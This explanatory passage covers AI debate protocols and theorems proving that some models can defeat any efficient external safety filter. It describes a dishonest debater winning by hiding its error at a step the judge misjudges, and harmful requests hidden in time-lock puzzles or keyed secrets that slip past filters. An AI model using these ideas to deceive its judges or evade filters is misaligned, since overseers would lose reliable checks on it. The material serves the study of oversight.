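Debate is meant for claims that are too large for a judge to check. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, human and model judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when one model argued alone and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These results measure average accuracy, but some forms of debate also come with a proof.

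Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed doubly-efficient debate, which treats a task as a long computation that sometimes relies on a person's judgment. An honest debater can win without doing much more work than the task itself requires, and the judge does far less. In a computation with a million steps, the debaters first state their results at the halfway point. If they disagree, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the dispute to one step, which the judge checks.

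The proof assumes that the judge gets that step right. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it defines human judgments as correct, so the human cannot be wrong. A model judge that is right about 99.9% of the million steps would still be wrong about 1,000 of them. A dishonest debater that knows one of those steps could win by making its error there, if the error changes the final answer.

Obfuscated arguments create a different problem, because the honest debater may not know which step to dispute. The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this. One model breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the second assigns each a probability, so the second model doesn't have to identify the false one.

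The guarantee for true claims requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes if the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. A chain of 1,024 necessary steps isn't stable, because even if each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 36% chance. Some true claims may have no stable argument. The judge must also still be reliable on the small claims at the end.

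### Can a filter catch every harmful prompt or output?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models defeat every safety filter of a certain kind. The filter can query a model but can't see its weights, and it must let ordinary prompts through.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly seal a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a certain amount of computation. In the proof, a harmful request is sealed in a puzzle inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle. The table lists this theorem and three related ones. "Any efficient filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input length.

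| What the filter reads | What the proof constructs | Cryptographic assumption | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A model that opens hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist | Any efficient filter |
| Prompts | A model with a public key | Public-key encryption exists | Any efficient filter |
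| Outputs | A model and a standard of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model |

A fifth result extends the problem to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It depends on assumptions about watermarks, hidden patterns that survive certain edits.

These theorems show that such models exist, but not that any current model behaves this way or that a particular filter will miss a particular attack. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may seem contrived, and reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model.

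The results on prompts also assume that ordinary prompts vary widely, because the hidden message has to blend in with them. They wouldn't cover a service that lets users choose from a short menu of prompts. All of the results concern filters outside the model, so they leave open whether a defence that examines the model's internal workings could succeed.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They argue that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter, and might make the original model unnecessary. This is plausible when judging an output is as hard as producing it, but judging is sometimes easier. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem on outputs applies when no efficient procedure can tell a harmful output from a harmless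 one, whereas the verifier in Freivalds' test can tell a wrong matrix product from a right one using only a few random column vectors.
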